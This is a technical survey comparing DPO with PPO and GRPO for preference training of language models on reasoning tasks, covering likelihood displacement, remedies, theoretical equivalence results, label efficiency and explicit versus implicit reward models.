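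$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the pairwise loss for a reward model, with the policy's implicit reward $\hat r(x,y)$ in place of the reward model's score. Zeng and colleagues note that more than one reward function generally fits preference data equally well. Reward functions that differ only by a constant for each problem also lead to the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the implicit reward can match any reward function up to such a constant, as long as the reference policy gives every solution a nonzero probability.

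### What each update does

The gradient of the loss shows how a training step changes the policy:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against this gradient, which pushes the preferred solution's probability up and the rejected one's down. The first factor inside the brackets is a weight between 0 and 1. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. The weight rises towards 1 if the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round and falls towards 0 as the policy separates the pair correctly, so training focuses mostly on pairs the policy still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a similar method without the weight, the model wrote meaningless text when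 summarising.

The weight on a pair's gradient falls slowly when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the DPO paper, it drops to 0.05 only when the difference between the two solutions' log-ratios reaches about 30. So DPO keeps widening that difference well after the policy has learned to prefer the right solution.

### Turning graded solutions into pairs

Most work on reasoning builds DPO's pairs from answer labels. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, and divided them into right and wrong by their final answers. They paired the first right solution with the first wrong one, the second with the second and so on, returning to the start of either set when it ran out. They took ten pairs per problem,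 or 55,000 to 60,000 in all. Doubling the number of pairs per problem raised accuracy only from 73.1% to 74.8%.

As with GRPO, a problem contributes nothing if every sample is right or every sample is wrong. The answer label then grades all the solutions equally, so none can serve as the preferred or the rejected half of a pair. If each sample has an independent chance $p$ of being right, the chance that $N$ samples include both kinds is

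$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance of sampling both a correct and an incorrect solution to pair is 34% with eight samples and 79% with 30. The chances are the same for a problem it solves 95% of the time.

Developers can fill an empty set in other ways. Pang and colleagues added GSM8K's human-written solution to the right set, so that hard problems still gave pairs. ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, has no worked solutions, so they dropped the questions that the model never answered correctly. As the model improved over three rounds of sampling and training, it gave too few wrong answers to pair with the right ones, and the number of ARC pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000. In the last round, they sampled more randomly to try to get more mistakes. A learned reward model could also rank two right solutions, but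 the pair would then be only as reliable as the reward model's scores.

### Two outcomes with the same loss

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training changes the log-probabilities of a right and a wrong solution in one of two ways:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the right solution's log-probability | +2 | −1 |
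| Change in the wrong solution's log-probability | −3 | −6 |
| Margin between the implicit rewards | 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 | 0.1 × (−1 + 6) = 0.5 |
| Loss | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| Weight on the next update | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Right solution's probability, relative to the start | 7.4 times | 0.37 times |

The loss started at 0.693, so both outcomes look like equal progress. In outcome B, however, the policy is now less likely to write the right solution. Both solutions in the pair have lost probability, which must have gone to other solutions.

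In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the loss falls but the preferred responses become less likely on average. They consider it benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Benign displacement is quite possible in mathematics, because there are usually many ways to write a correct solution.

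Displacement may not show up early in training. In an example from *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the probability of the preferred response rises slowly before it falls, while that of the rejected response falls throughout.

### Why similar solutions make it worse

A right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem often share most of their tokens. *Challenges of Sample Inefficiency (CSI)*, a blog post comparing DPO and PPO, gives an extreme example with two solutions for the volume of a box measuring 20 by 5 by 6 centimetres. Both state the formula and substitute the numbers in the same words, but one ends with 600 and the other with 500. In the post's experiment, training a model with DPO on this pair alone made both solutions less likely.

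The tokens before the first difference add the same amount to both solutions' log-probabilities. These amounts cancel in the loss, so DPO does not directly make these correct steps more likely. After the difference, DPO raises the probability of "cubic centimetres" following 600 and lowers the probability of the same words following 500. The model represents the two contexts almost identically, so lowering one probability tends to lower the other.

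These opposing pushes may not balance. Raising the probability of a token the model already writes with near certainty changes the weights little, while lowering the probability of an unlikely token can change them more. GRPO also pushes wrong solutions down, and *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) identifies both unlikely wrong responses and the similarity of wrong responses to right ones as causes of displacement in GRPO.

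Razin and colleagues developed a measure of this similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the vector that the model computes from the text so far and uses to predict the next token. If $h_c$ is the sum of these vectors over the preferred response and $h_r$ is the sum over the rejected one, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle h_c, h_r \rangle - \lVert h_c \rVert^2$$

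where the first term is the inner product of the two sums. A higher score means more similar responses. The researchers trained three models on sets of 512 pairs from a general chat dataset, grouped by score. In every model, sets with higher scores produced more displacement, and sets with low scores made the preferred responses more likely.

Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement in the same tests, although Pal and colleagues had suggested it as a predictor in 2024 when they proposed DPO-Positive, an early remedy. Token overlap is therefore only a rough guide, at least for chat. It may work better for mathematics, where solutions with nearly the same words also tend to have similar representations, but the tests did not include mathematics.

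### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues found that displacement can be severe even with one prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the main gains went to harmless variants such as "yes".

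DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a very similar one, and some of the probability went to harmful answers. Training only on pairs of two refusals was enough to cause the drop, and so was training only on pairs of two harmful answers.

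The evidence from reasoning tasks is less dramatic. Pang and colleagues found that under plain DPO, correct solutions became less likely on GSM8K and barely more likely on MATH and ARC. In the blog's box example, most of the model's printed answers were still correct but worded differently from the training pair, which suggests that much of the displacement was benign.

*MaPPO* (2025) also describes a squeezing effect, in which DPO moves probability from nearly all responses to the one that was already most likely under the model. This would help when that response is correct, but it could reinforce mistakes on hard problems, where the most likely response is often wrong.

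### Adding a likelihood term

A simple remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred solution. Pang and colleagues used

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|}$$

where $|y_c|$ is the number of tokens in the preferred solution and $\alpha$, which they set to 1, controls the strength of the added term. This term breaks the tie between the two outcomes in the table. If the right solution has 100 tokens and starts with a log-probability of −50, the total loss is 0.474 + 0.48 = 0.954 in outcome A and 0.474 + 0.51 = 0.984 in outcome B. The difference is small, but it always favours making the right solution more likely.

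Pang and colleagues compared the methods on pairs from the first round of sampling, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-2-70B-chat) | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the right solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

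The likelihood term helped on all three tests, and doing SFT first did not replace it. On GSM8K, DPO with the likelihood term also did much better than SFT alone. One likely reason is that SFT on right solutions also made wrong ones more likely, as Pang and colleagues observed, because the two are so similar. On MATH, DPO with the term beat SFT by only 0.9 points, so imitation probably accounts for most of the gain. Displacement can't fully explain plain DPO's failure on MATH, since the right solutions did not become less likely.

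These results come from an older model that learned from its own samples. Pang and colleagues caution that the extra term may not be necessary when the solutions come from other models. The term is now easy to try because TRL, an open-source training library, offers it as a setting, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the preferred solution becomes less likely than under the reference policy, so the penalty would apply in outcome B but not in outcome A.

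### Filtering pairs and changing the penalty

Developers can also remove the pairs that cause the problem. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. This raised the refusal rate more than adding a likelihood term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell when they kept more. A developer with only 500 judged pairs would be left with 25 to 75, so filtering is much less attractive when labels are scarce. It makes more sense when answer labels can easily supply thousands of pairs.

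Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the KL penalty. The penalty in the shared objective covers every possible solution, but DPO computes its loss only on the solutions in the pairs. They prove that the same loss follows from an objective that penalises only those solutions. If $t$ is a solution's probability divided by its reference probability, the solution's contribution to the KL penalty is proportional to $t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. The optimal policy under the restricted objective therefore gives each solution in the data at most about 37% of its reference probability, provided that some unseen solution has at least as high a reward.

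Their method, SquaredPO, replaces $t \log t$ with $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$, where the probability has not changed. In the resulting loss, $\beta$ is divided by $t$ for each solution, so it doubles for a preferred solution that has lost half its probability. Pipano and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using GPT-4 to compare each trained model with the original. After one pass through the data, DPO won 51.8% of comparisons and SquaredPO won 50.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, DPO won only 34.7%, while SquaredPO won 51.0%.

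Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass kept becoming less likely in each later pass, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. This is good evidence against making many passes over the same pairs with plain DPO, which is tempting when pairs are scarce. However, SquaredPO prevented damage without improving much on the original model, and the paper does not test reasoning.

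### The same effect in GRPO

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that displacement can occur without a fixed set of pairs. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, they applied a single GRPO update to each mathematics problem that had both right and wrong rollouts, and measured how the right rollouts' log-probabilities changed. They reset the model each time so that problems could not affect one another. Some right rollouts barely became more likely, and others became less likely. The effect was strongest when the wrong rollouts were nearly correct or had the right answer in the wrong format.

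Ignoring the wrong rollouts usually made the likelihood of the right ones rise much more, but it lowered average accuracy by 1.3%, so penalizing wrong solutions is useful overall. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on the tokens in wrong solutions that did most to hold back the right ones. This consistently improved models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also recommends treating wrong solutions token by token, after a similar comparison on 40 MATH problems.

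Unlike DPO on fixed pairs, PPO and GRPO can correct training that makes a bad solution more likely. The policy will probably generate that solution in a later batch, and the verifier or reward model can then give it a low score.

### Every PPO solution also minimises the DPO loss

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued more generally that DPO permits solutions that PPO rules out. Their theorem states that every policy that results from fitting a reward model to a set of pairs and then running PPO also minimises the DPO loss on those pairs, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not PPO solutions.

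The first half follows from the derivation of DPO. For any reward function that fits the pairs as well as possible, the optimal policy has an implicit reward that differs from that function only by a constant for each problem. The constant cancels within a pair, so the policy's DPO loss equals the reward function's pairwise loss, which is already as low as possible.

For the second half, Xu and colleagues gave a counterexample with three possible answers and one labelled pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$:

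| | $y_1$ (preferred) | $y_2$ (rejected) | $y_3$ (not judged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. It is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$, however much probability the policy gives $y_3$. PPO's optimum $\pi^*$ gives $y_3$ zero probability, because it multiplies each reference probability by a positive number and the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero.

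The theorem assumes that both methods minimise their losses exactly and that PPO finds the true optimum for its reward model. The counterexample also needs a reference policy that gives $y_3$ a probability of exactly zero, which a standard language model never does. If that probability is above zero, any policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the optimum for some reward function that fits the pairs equally well, so the strict difference between the methods disappears.

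PPO is safer than DPO only if the reward model gives sensible scores to solutions that no one labelled. Suppose the reference probabilities in the example are changed to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 for $y_1$, $y_2$ and the unlabelled $y_3$, with $\beta = 0.1$, and the reward model scores $y_1$ at 0.5 and $y_2$ at −0.5. If it scores $y_3$ at 0, PPO's optimum gives $y_1$ a probability above 99%. If it wrongly scores $y_3$ at 1, the optimum gives $y_3$ a probability of 97%.

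The warning about DPO still partly applies to real models. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, showed that even when the reference policy gives every response some probability, the policies that minimise the DPO loss include ones that put nearly all their probability on responses outside the data. Raising $\beta$ slows the move towards such policies but does not rule them out. The proof assumes that each response has its own parameter and appears in only one pair. Language models share parameters across responses, so training on one pair also affects solutions outside it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found, for example, that one update on a preferred response also made responses with a similar meaning more likely. This can make new solutions with good reasoning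 more likely, but the DPO loss does not guarantee it.

Fisch and colleagues proposed a compromise between the two methods. A developer first fits a reward model to the labels, then trains the policy so that the difference between its implicit rewards for two solutions matches the difference between the reward model's scores for them. If the scores differ by 1.5, pushing the implicit rewards more than 1.5 apart increases the loss. The reward model can score solutions that no one has judged, so this method can use unlabelled data without sampling during training.

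Xu and colleagues tested the theorem with only eight prompts, eight possible responses and simple neural networks. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO still learned the best policy because the KL penalty applied to everything it sampled. The test supports their explanation, but it can't show how often the problem occurs in a language model that has already learned to write sensible solutions.

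## How much each method can learn from few labels

PPO with a learned reward model can beat DPO on the same preference pairs, even though it has no extra information about annotators' preferences. The reward model learns those preferences only from the labels, and PPO's rollouts add no information about them because only the reward model scores the rollouts. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions. It concludes that they differ in practice because a reward model is easier to learn from limited data than a policy.

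### When both methods reach the same policy

Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as DPO's implicit reward. Fitting it to the preference pairs is then the same problem as minimising the DPO loss, so the best-fitting reward model is the implicit reward of DPO's trained policy. The derivation of DPO implies that this policy is optimal for that reward, so PPO learns the same policy.

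PPO with a learned reward model and DPO would produce the same policy under three assumptions: the reward model and the language model cover the same reward functions, training finds the exact optimum at each stage, and the language model can represent the best policy. Under these assumptions, the two methods would agree whether they were trained on 50 pairs or 5 million, however poorly the pairs cover the possible solutions. If one method learns more from few labels, at least one assumption must be false.

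### Judging a solution and producing one

Swamy and colleagues base their explanation on the generation-verification gap, which is the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. Checking a proposed root of an equation takes one substitution, while finding the root may take a page of algebra. A reward model only has to score answers, so a fairly simple function may be enough, and neural networks may need fewer examples to learn simple functions. PPO then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, whereas DPO searches all policies.

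A maze illustrates why DPO may need more labels than a reward model. A few successful routes, each paired with a failed one, can teach a reward model that a route should reach the exit without crossing a wall. DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs, and the policy has to know which way to turn at every point, so DPO needs pairs that cover the whole maze.

This argument works only if training favours simple functions when these fit the data, which is an acknowledged weakness. The reward model and the policy are often networks of the same size that can represent equally many functions, so standard theory would otherwise predict that they need equally many labels. There is a good deal of evidence that training does favour simple functions, but no agreed explanation of why.

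They tested the idea on summarisation with the small open Pythia models. One arm ran DPO on the human preference pairs. The other fitted a reward model to the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. Both arms used the same starting model, settings and number of updates. GPT-4o judged the results, and the arm with the reward model clearly won. A reward model fitted to the original pairs could also improve a policy already trained with DPO on those pairs, and it helped more than a second pass of DPO.

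Using DPO in both arms rules out differences between optimisers, but it also means that the experiments don't include PPO. The second arm had new samples as well as a reward model, so its win could be due to either. Swamy and colleagues ran a narrower test that avoids this problem. They trained three kinds of reward on the same pairs, from the same starting model, and measured how well each ranked human preference pairs it had not seen. A standard reward model did best, so it had evidently learned more from the same labels. A reward equal to the policy's log-probability came next, and DPO's implicit reward did worst.

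If the explanation is correct, the reward model's advantage should disappear when judging an answer is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they asked for two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, and the reward model improved the win rate by about 1% at most. Second, they replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many words it shares, in order, with one particular human summary. Judging by this measure requires knowledge of the human summary, and a policy with that knowledge can copy it. The reward model didn't help at all in this case.

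They also trained both arms on smaller and smaller fractions of the human pairs. The arm with the reward model stayed 10 to 12 percentage points ahead. This suggests that its advantage persists when labels are scarce, but not that it grows. The hypothesis predicts that the gap will close with unlimited labels, but the dataset was apparently too small to show this.

It is unclear whether judging a mathematical solution is as easy as judging a summary. A program with an answer key can check a solution instantly, but a learned reward model has no key and may have to solve much of the problem again to detect a mistake.

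### When one of the models is too weak

The equivalence also fails when one of the models can't represent what it needs to. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens in each case, assuming unlimited labels and exact training. They measured success by the shared objective under the true reward.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model is too weak |
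|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO does at least as well, sometimes better |
| Policy is too weak | The two-stage method does at least as well, sometimes better | Either can win |

A small example shows why a weak policy hurts DPO. A problem has three possible answers, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. Two answers are right, with a reward of 12 each, the third is wrong, with a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The policy is so limited that making one right answer more likely relative to the wrong one makes the other right answer less likely by the same factor.

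The labels favour both right answers equally, so DPO gains nothing by shifting towards either one and leaves all three probabilities at one third. The two-stage method first learns that both answers are good, and can then give up one to make the other much more likely. At the limit of what the policy can represent, the right answers have a combined probability of 88%, compared with 67% under DPO, and the shared objective is 9.9 instead of 8.0. Collecting new pairs during training doesn't solve DPO's problem in this example, even with a sampling scheme designed to improve it. The same might happen with a small policy that can master only one of two valid ways to solve a problem.

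If the reward model is too weak to represent the true reward, PPO trains the policy towards a distorted reward, and more labels can't correct the distortion. DPO avoids this by fitting the policy to the labels directly. If the policy is also too weak, the two methods perform equally well when the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions. Otherwise the result depends on which model comes closer to the true reward.

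Shi and colleagues found the predicted pattern with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Their version of DPO collected new preference pairs during training. Their two-stage method used a regression loss instead of PPO, so the results support the general argument about reward models more than PPO itself.

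Having few labels can have a similar effect to using a weak model. A large network fitted to 500 preference pairs may still give poor scores, because too many different scoring functions fit those pairs. Which method does worse then depends on which has to estimate the more complicated function.

### Why DPO needs a value for every token

A reward model gives one score to a finished solution. A policy chooses one token at a time, so it has to know how promising each token is before the solution is complete. Shi and colleagues write the optimal policy's choice of the next token as

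$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; e^{q^*(y_t)/\beta}, \qquad q^*(y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{completions} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before $y_t$, and the average is over every way the reference policy might finish the solution after $y_t$. For the last token, $q^*$ is the reward.

Suppose correct solutions have a reward of 1, wrong ones have 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The policy can begin a solution by factorising an expression or by expanding it, and the reference policy does each half the time. It reaches the right answer in 60% of cases after factorising and 20% after expanding. Factorising then has a value of 0.95 and expanding has a value of 0.84, so the optimal policy factorises 75% of the time. A reward model that judges finished solutions never has to compare the two openings, since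 neither is a mistake, but DPO has to learn the comparison from its preference pairs.

The token values also depend on the reference policy. If the reference policy were better at finishing solutions that start by expanding, the correct value for that opening would rise, even though the true reward had not changed. DPO therefore has to learn a mixture of what counts as a good solution and what the reference policy can do.

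PPO's policy has to learn the same token probabilities as DPO's, but it can learn them from rollouts, which take computing time but no further labels. Swamy and colleagues explain that converting between token values and a policy takes little more than an exponential or a logarithm, while turning a reward into a policy means solving a reinforcement learning problem. PPO solves that problem by computation, whereas DPO has to infer the solution from the labels. Needing fewer labels only helps PPO if this computation goes well, and it sometimes doesn't, as when the value model fails on long solutions.

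### How many labels a reward model could save

Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which they could calculate the difference between the two methods. Each response consists of two tokens. The first token is described by $d$ numerical features, but only a small number $k$ of them affect its reward. Reward-model training can use this by favoring solutions with few features. DPO can't, because the value of the first token also depends on which second token the reference policy is likely to produce, and that may depend on all $d$ features.

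Each labelled pair has a true difference in reward between its two responses and an estimated one. The error is the squared gap between these two values, averaged over the pairs. With $n$ pairs, the error of the best reward-model estimator is at most of the order of $k \log d / n$, while the error for DPO is of the order of $d/n$.

With 1,000 features, of which 50 matter, $k \log d$ is 50 × 6.9, or about 345. The ratio between the two errors is therefore 1,000 / 345, or about 2.9. If the unknown constants in both formulas were equal, DPO would need about 2.9 times as many pairs to reach the same error. Using 5% of the features is fairly realistic, since Shi and colleagues cite a finding that an effective reward model built on frozen features can use as few as 4.2% to 7.5% of them.

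The result has serious limits as a guide to small datasets. The proof that DPO can't do better than $d/n$ applies only when $n$ is at least of the order of $d^2$, which is about a million pairs in this example. The reward model also needs an unusual estimator, and the choice of estimator makes a large difference:

| Method | Order of the error | Value with a million pairs, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
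| Reward model limited to $k$ features | $k \log d / n$ | 0.00035 |
| Reward model with a penalty on large weights | $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ | 0.019 |
| DPO | $d/n$ | 0.001 |

The first estimator has to find the best 50 of 1,000 features, and there are about $10^{85}$ ways to choose them, far too many to search directly. The second is practical to compute, but its guarantee is weaker than DPO's once there are a million pairs. The proof therefore establishes an advantage only for the first estimator. The second may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show this.

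The bounds on the final policy are looser still. With a million pairs, again ignoring constants, the two-stage policy falls short of the optimum by at most about 0.59, while DPO's can fall short by about 1.0 in the worst case. Above roughly 2.9 million pairs, the two-stage method's upper bound exceeds DPO's lower bound, so the bounds no longer guarantee any difference.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) object that the construction uses non-standard reward models and an estimation method tailored to one reward. Shi and colleagues also fix the weights for the second token at their true values, and their theorems don't directly extend to three or more tokens. They accept that the setting is special but argue that the underlying cause is general, because a policy always has to learn token values. That seems reasonable as a qualitative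 point, but the factor of 2.9 is not a sound basis for planning how many solutions to label.

### Earlier bounds that depend on the size of the dataset

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) had already compared the two methods without assuming a sparse reward. It studied rewards that are weighted sums of $d_R$ features and policies built from $d_P$ features, and measured how far the average true reward of each method's policy falls short of the best possible. The part of the shortfall that comes from limited data is of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for the two-stage method and $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO.

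DPO's error shrinks faster as labels accumulate, but it starts higher when $\beta$ is small. With 1,000 features for both models, $\beta = 0.1$ and equal constants, the two errors cross at 100,000 pairs:

| Preference pairs | Two-stage method | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.010 |

The analysis favours a reward model when labels are scarce and DPO when they are plentiful. However, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the shortfall in reward can't exceed 1. At 500 pairs, the bounds for both methods are above 1, so they can't show which method is better. DPO's bound also holds only with a minimum number of pairs.

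Much of the crossover comes from keeping $\beta$ fixed. Both methods also lose some reward because the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, and this loss grows with $\beta$. In the theory, the two-stage method can reduce $\beta$ freely, but DPO has to balance this loss against an error that grows as $1/\beta$ when $\beta$ shrinks. Nika and colleagues found that the best compromise sets $\beta$ in proportion to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. DPO's error is then of the order of $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and the methods differ only in the number of features. If the policy needs four times as many features as the reward model, DPO needs about four times as many pairs as the two-stage method to reach the same error.

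Their analysis agrees with Shi and colleagues' on weak reward models. If no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward, the bound for the two-stage method includes a constant error that more labels can't remove. Lowering $\beta$ as the dataset grows can shrink the corresponding error for DPO. Shi and colleagues mainly add that label efficiency can still differ when both models have the same number of features.

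### A test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs

Shi and colleagues also varied the number of labels. They started from GPT-2-large after SFT and used PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset with separate labels for which response was better overall and which was safer. For each set of labels, they trained a standard reward model and a DPO policy on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, repeated the runs three times, and compared the reward model with DPO's implicit reward. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model did better than the implicit reward on both sets of labels.

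This result supports the theory at dataset sizes that many developers could afford, and it doesn't depend on special estimators. But the test is small and uses an old model. It compares two sets of scores, so it doesn't show whether training with PPO on the better scores would produce a better policy. Safety is also quite different from mathematics, because a model can often detect an unsafe answer from its subject and tone, while a single wrong digit can make a solution incorrect.

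### Reward models trained on mathematics

The closest evidence on reasoning comes from Razin and colleagues, who compared standard ("explicit") reward models with DPO's implicit reward. The two models in each comparison started from the same language model, trained on the same preference pairs with the same loss, and differed only in how they computed the score.

Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend too heavily on exact wording. Suppose training makes one update on a preferred solution $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. If only the output layer changes, the explicit score of another solution $\bar y$ changes in proportion to

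$$\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y_c} - h_{y_r} \rangle$$

where $h$ is the model's hidden embedding of each complete solution together with its problem. A solution with a similar meaning to the preferred one usually has a similar embedding, so its score also rises, even if it uses different words. An implicit score changes according to which tokens the solutions share. Raising the probability of "yes" can take probability away from "certainly", although both mean the same thing. In a simplified case with one-token responses, Razin and colleagues proved that the implicit reward ranks tokens that were absent from the training data no better than chance.

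In a small experiment, explicit reward models generalized far better than implicit ones. The models had about a billion parameters and were trained on 80 prompts, with eight handwritten responses, to prefer agreement over disagreement. On paraphrases of these responses, the explicit models were right every time. The implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, so they had mostly learned to rank the paraphrases the wrong way round.

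Razin and colleagues trained six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. They repeated each run three times. They also trained the same models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. The table shows the percentage of new pairs that each kind of reward ranked correctly, where guessing would score 50%. RewardBench is a separate collection of test pairs.

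| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 on mathematics | Mathematics, same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| 1,000 on mathematics | Mathematics, RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| 1,000 on mathematics | Code, RewardBench | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| 2,000 on chat | Chat, same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| 2,000 on chat | Mathematics, RewardBench | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| 2,000 on chat | Mathematics, RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
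| 2,000 on chat | Code, RewardBench | 75.4 | 83.0 |

After training on 1,000 pairs of mathematics answers, the explicit and implicit rewards were equally accurate on test data similar to the training data. On mathematics from another source, the explicit reward remained accurate, while the implicit reward's accuracy fell close to chance. But the implicit reward was better when the subject changed. It was more accurate on code after training on mathematics, and on both code and one of the mathematics sets after training on chat. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation of this reversal to future work.

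In PPO, the reward model mostly has to score new, differently worded solutions to problems like those in its training data. This resembles the change of source more than the change of subject, so the results favour an explicit reward model for this purpose. A developer who has labels only for mathematics and wants to train on code can't draw the same conclusion. Accuracies near 98% after only 1,000 pairs also suggest that the solutions were easy to tell apart, perhaps partly by style. A reward model could score this well on ready-made pairs and still miss subtle errors in a policy's own solutions.

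### A challenge to the generation-verification explanation

Razin and colleagues dispute part of Swamy and colleagues' account. They proved that an implicit reward can judge answers well without the model learning to generate good ones. For an implicit reward to rank every right answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$, the total probability of right answers has to rise by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, that factor is 2.7, so a policy that solves a problem once in a million attempts could rank all its solutions correctly while still solving it fewer than three times in a million.

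An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles showed that a model can learn to rank answers without learning to produce correct ones. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. After training on 1,000 networks of ten points each, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0%. Yet the model behind the implicit reward produced no valid routes when prompted for one per network.

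The two groups are partly explaining different things. Swamy and colleagues mainly try to explain why policies trained through a reward model are better, and Razin and colleagues accept that the generation-verification gap may contribute to that. The groups disagree about the ranking tests, in which Swamy and colleagues also found implicit rewards less accurate. Sensitivity to wording could explain that result, since good summaries can use many different words. This explanation would also fit the Hamiltonian experiment, where every answer uses the same ten labels, so no answer can be paraphrased. The ROUGE-L result fits both accounts, because a score based on exact words should not penalise a reward for depending on them.

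Both explanations give a reason to prefer a separate reward model when labels are few, but they differ on which reasoning problems should benefit most. If the generation-verification gap is the main cause, the advantage should be largest on problems that are hard to solve and easy to check. If wording is the main cause, the advantage should be largest where correct solutions vary most in how they are written, and smaller for short answers or code in a fixed format.

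### Label counts on reasoning tasks

None of these four papers compares the methods on a reasoning task while varying the number of labels. Swamy and colleagues varied the number of labels for summaries, and Shi and colleagues did so for safety preferences. Razin and colleagues used mathematics, but always with 1,000 pairs, and they measured how well the rewards ranked solutions without training a policy on those rewards. Nika and colleagues' comparison is theoretical.

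The counts in these studies are also hard to convert into numbers of answer labels. The theoretical results treat each preference pair as separate evidence, but pairs built from the same few answer labels overlap heavily. Pang and colleagues gained little from doubling the pairs per problem on GSM8K, but they did not train a reward model for comparison.

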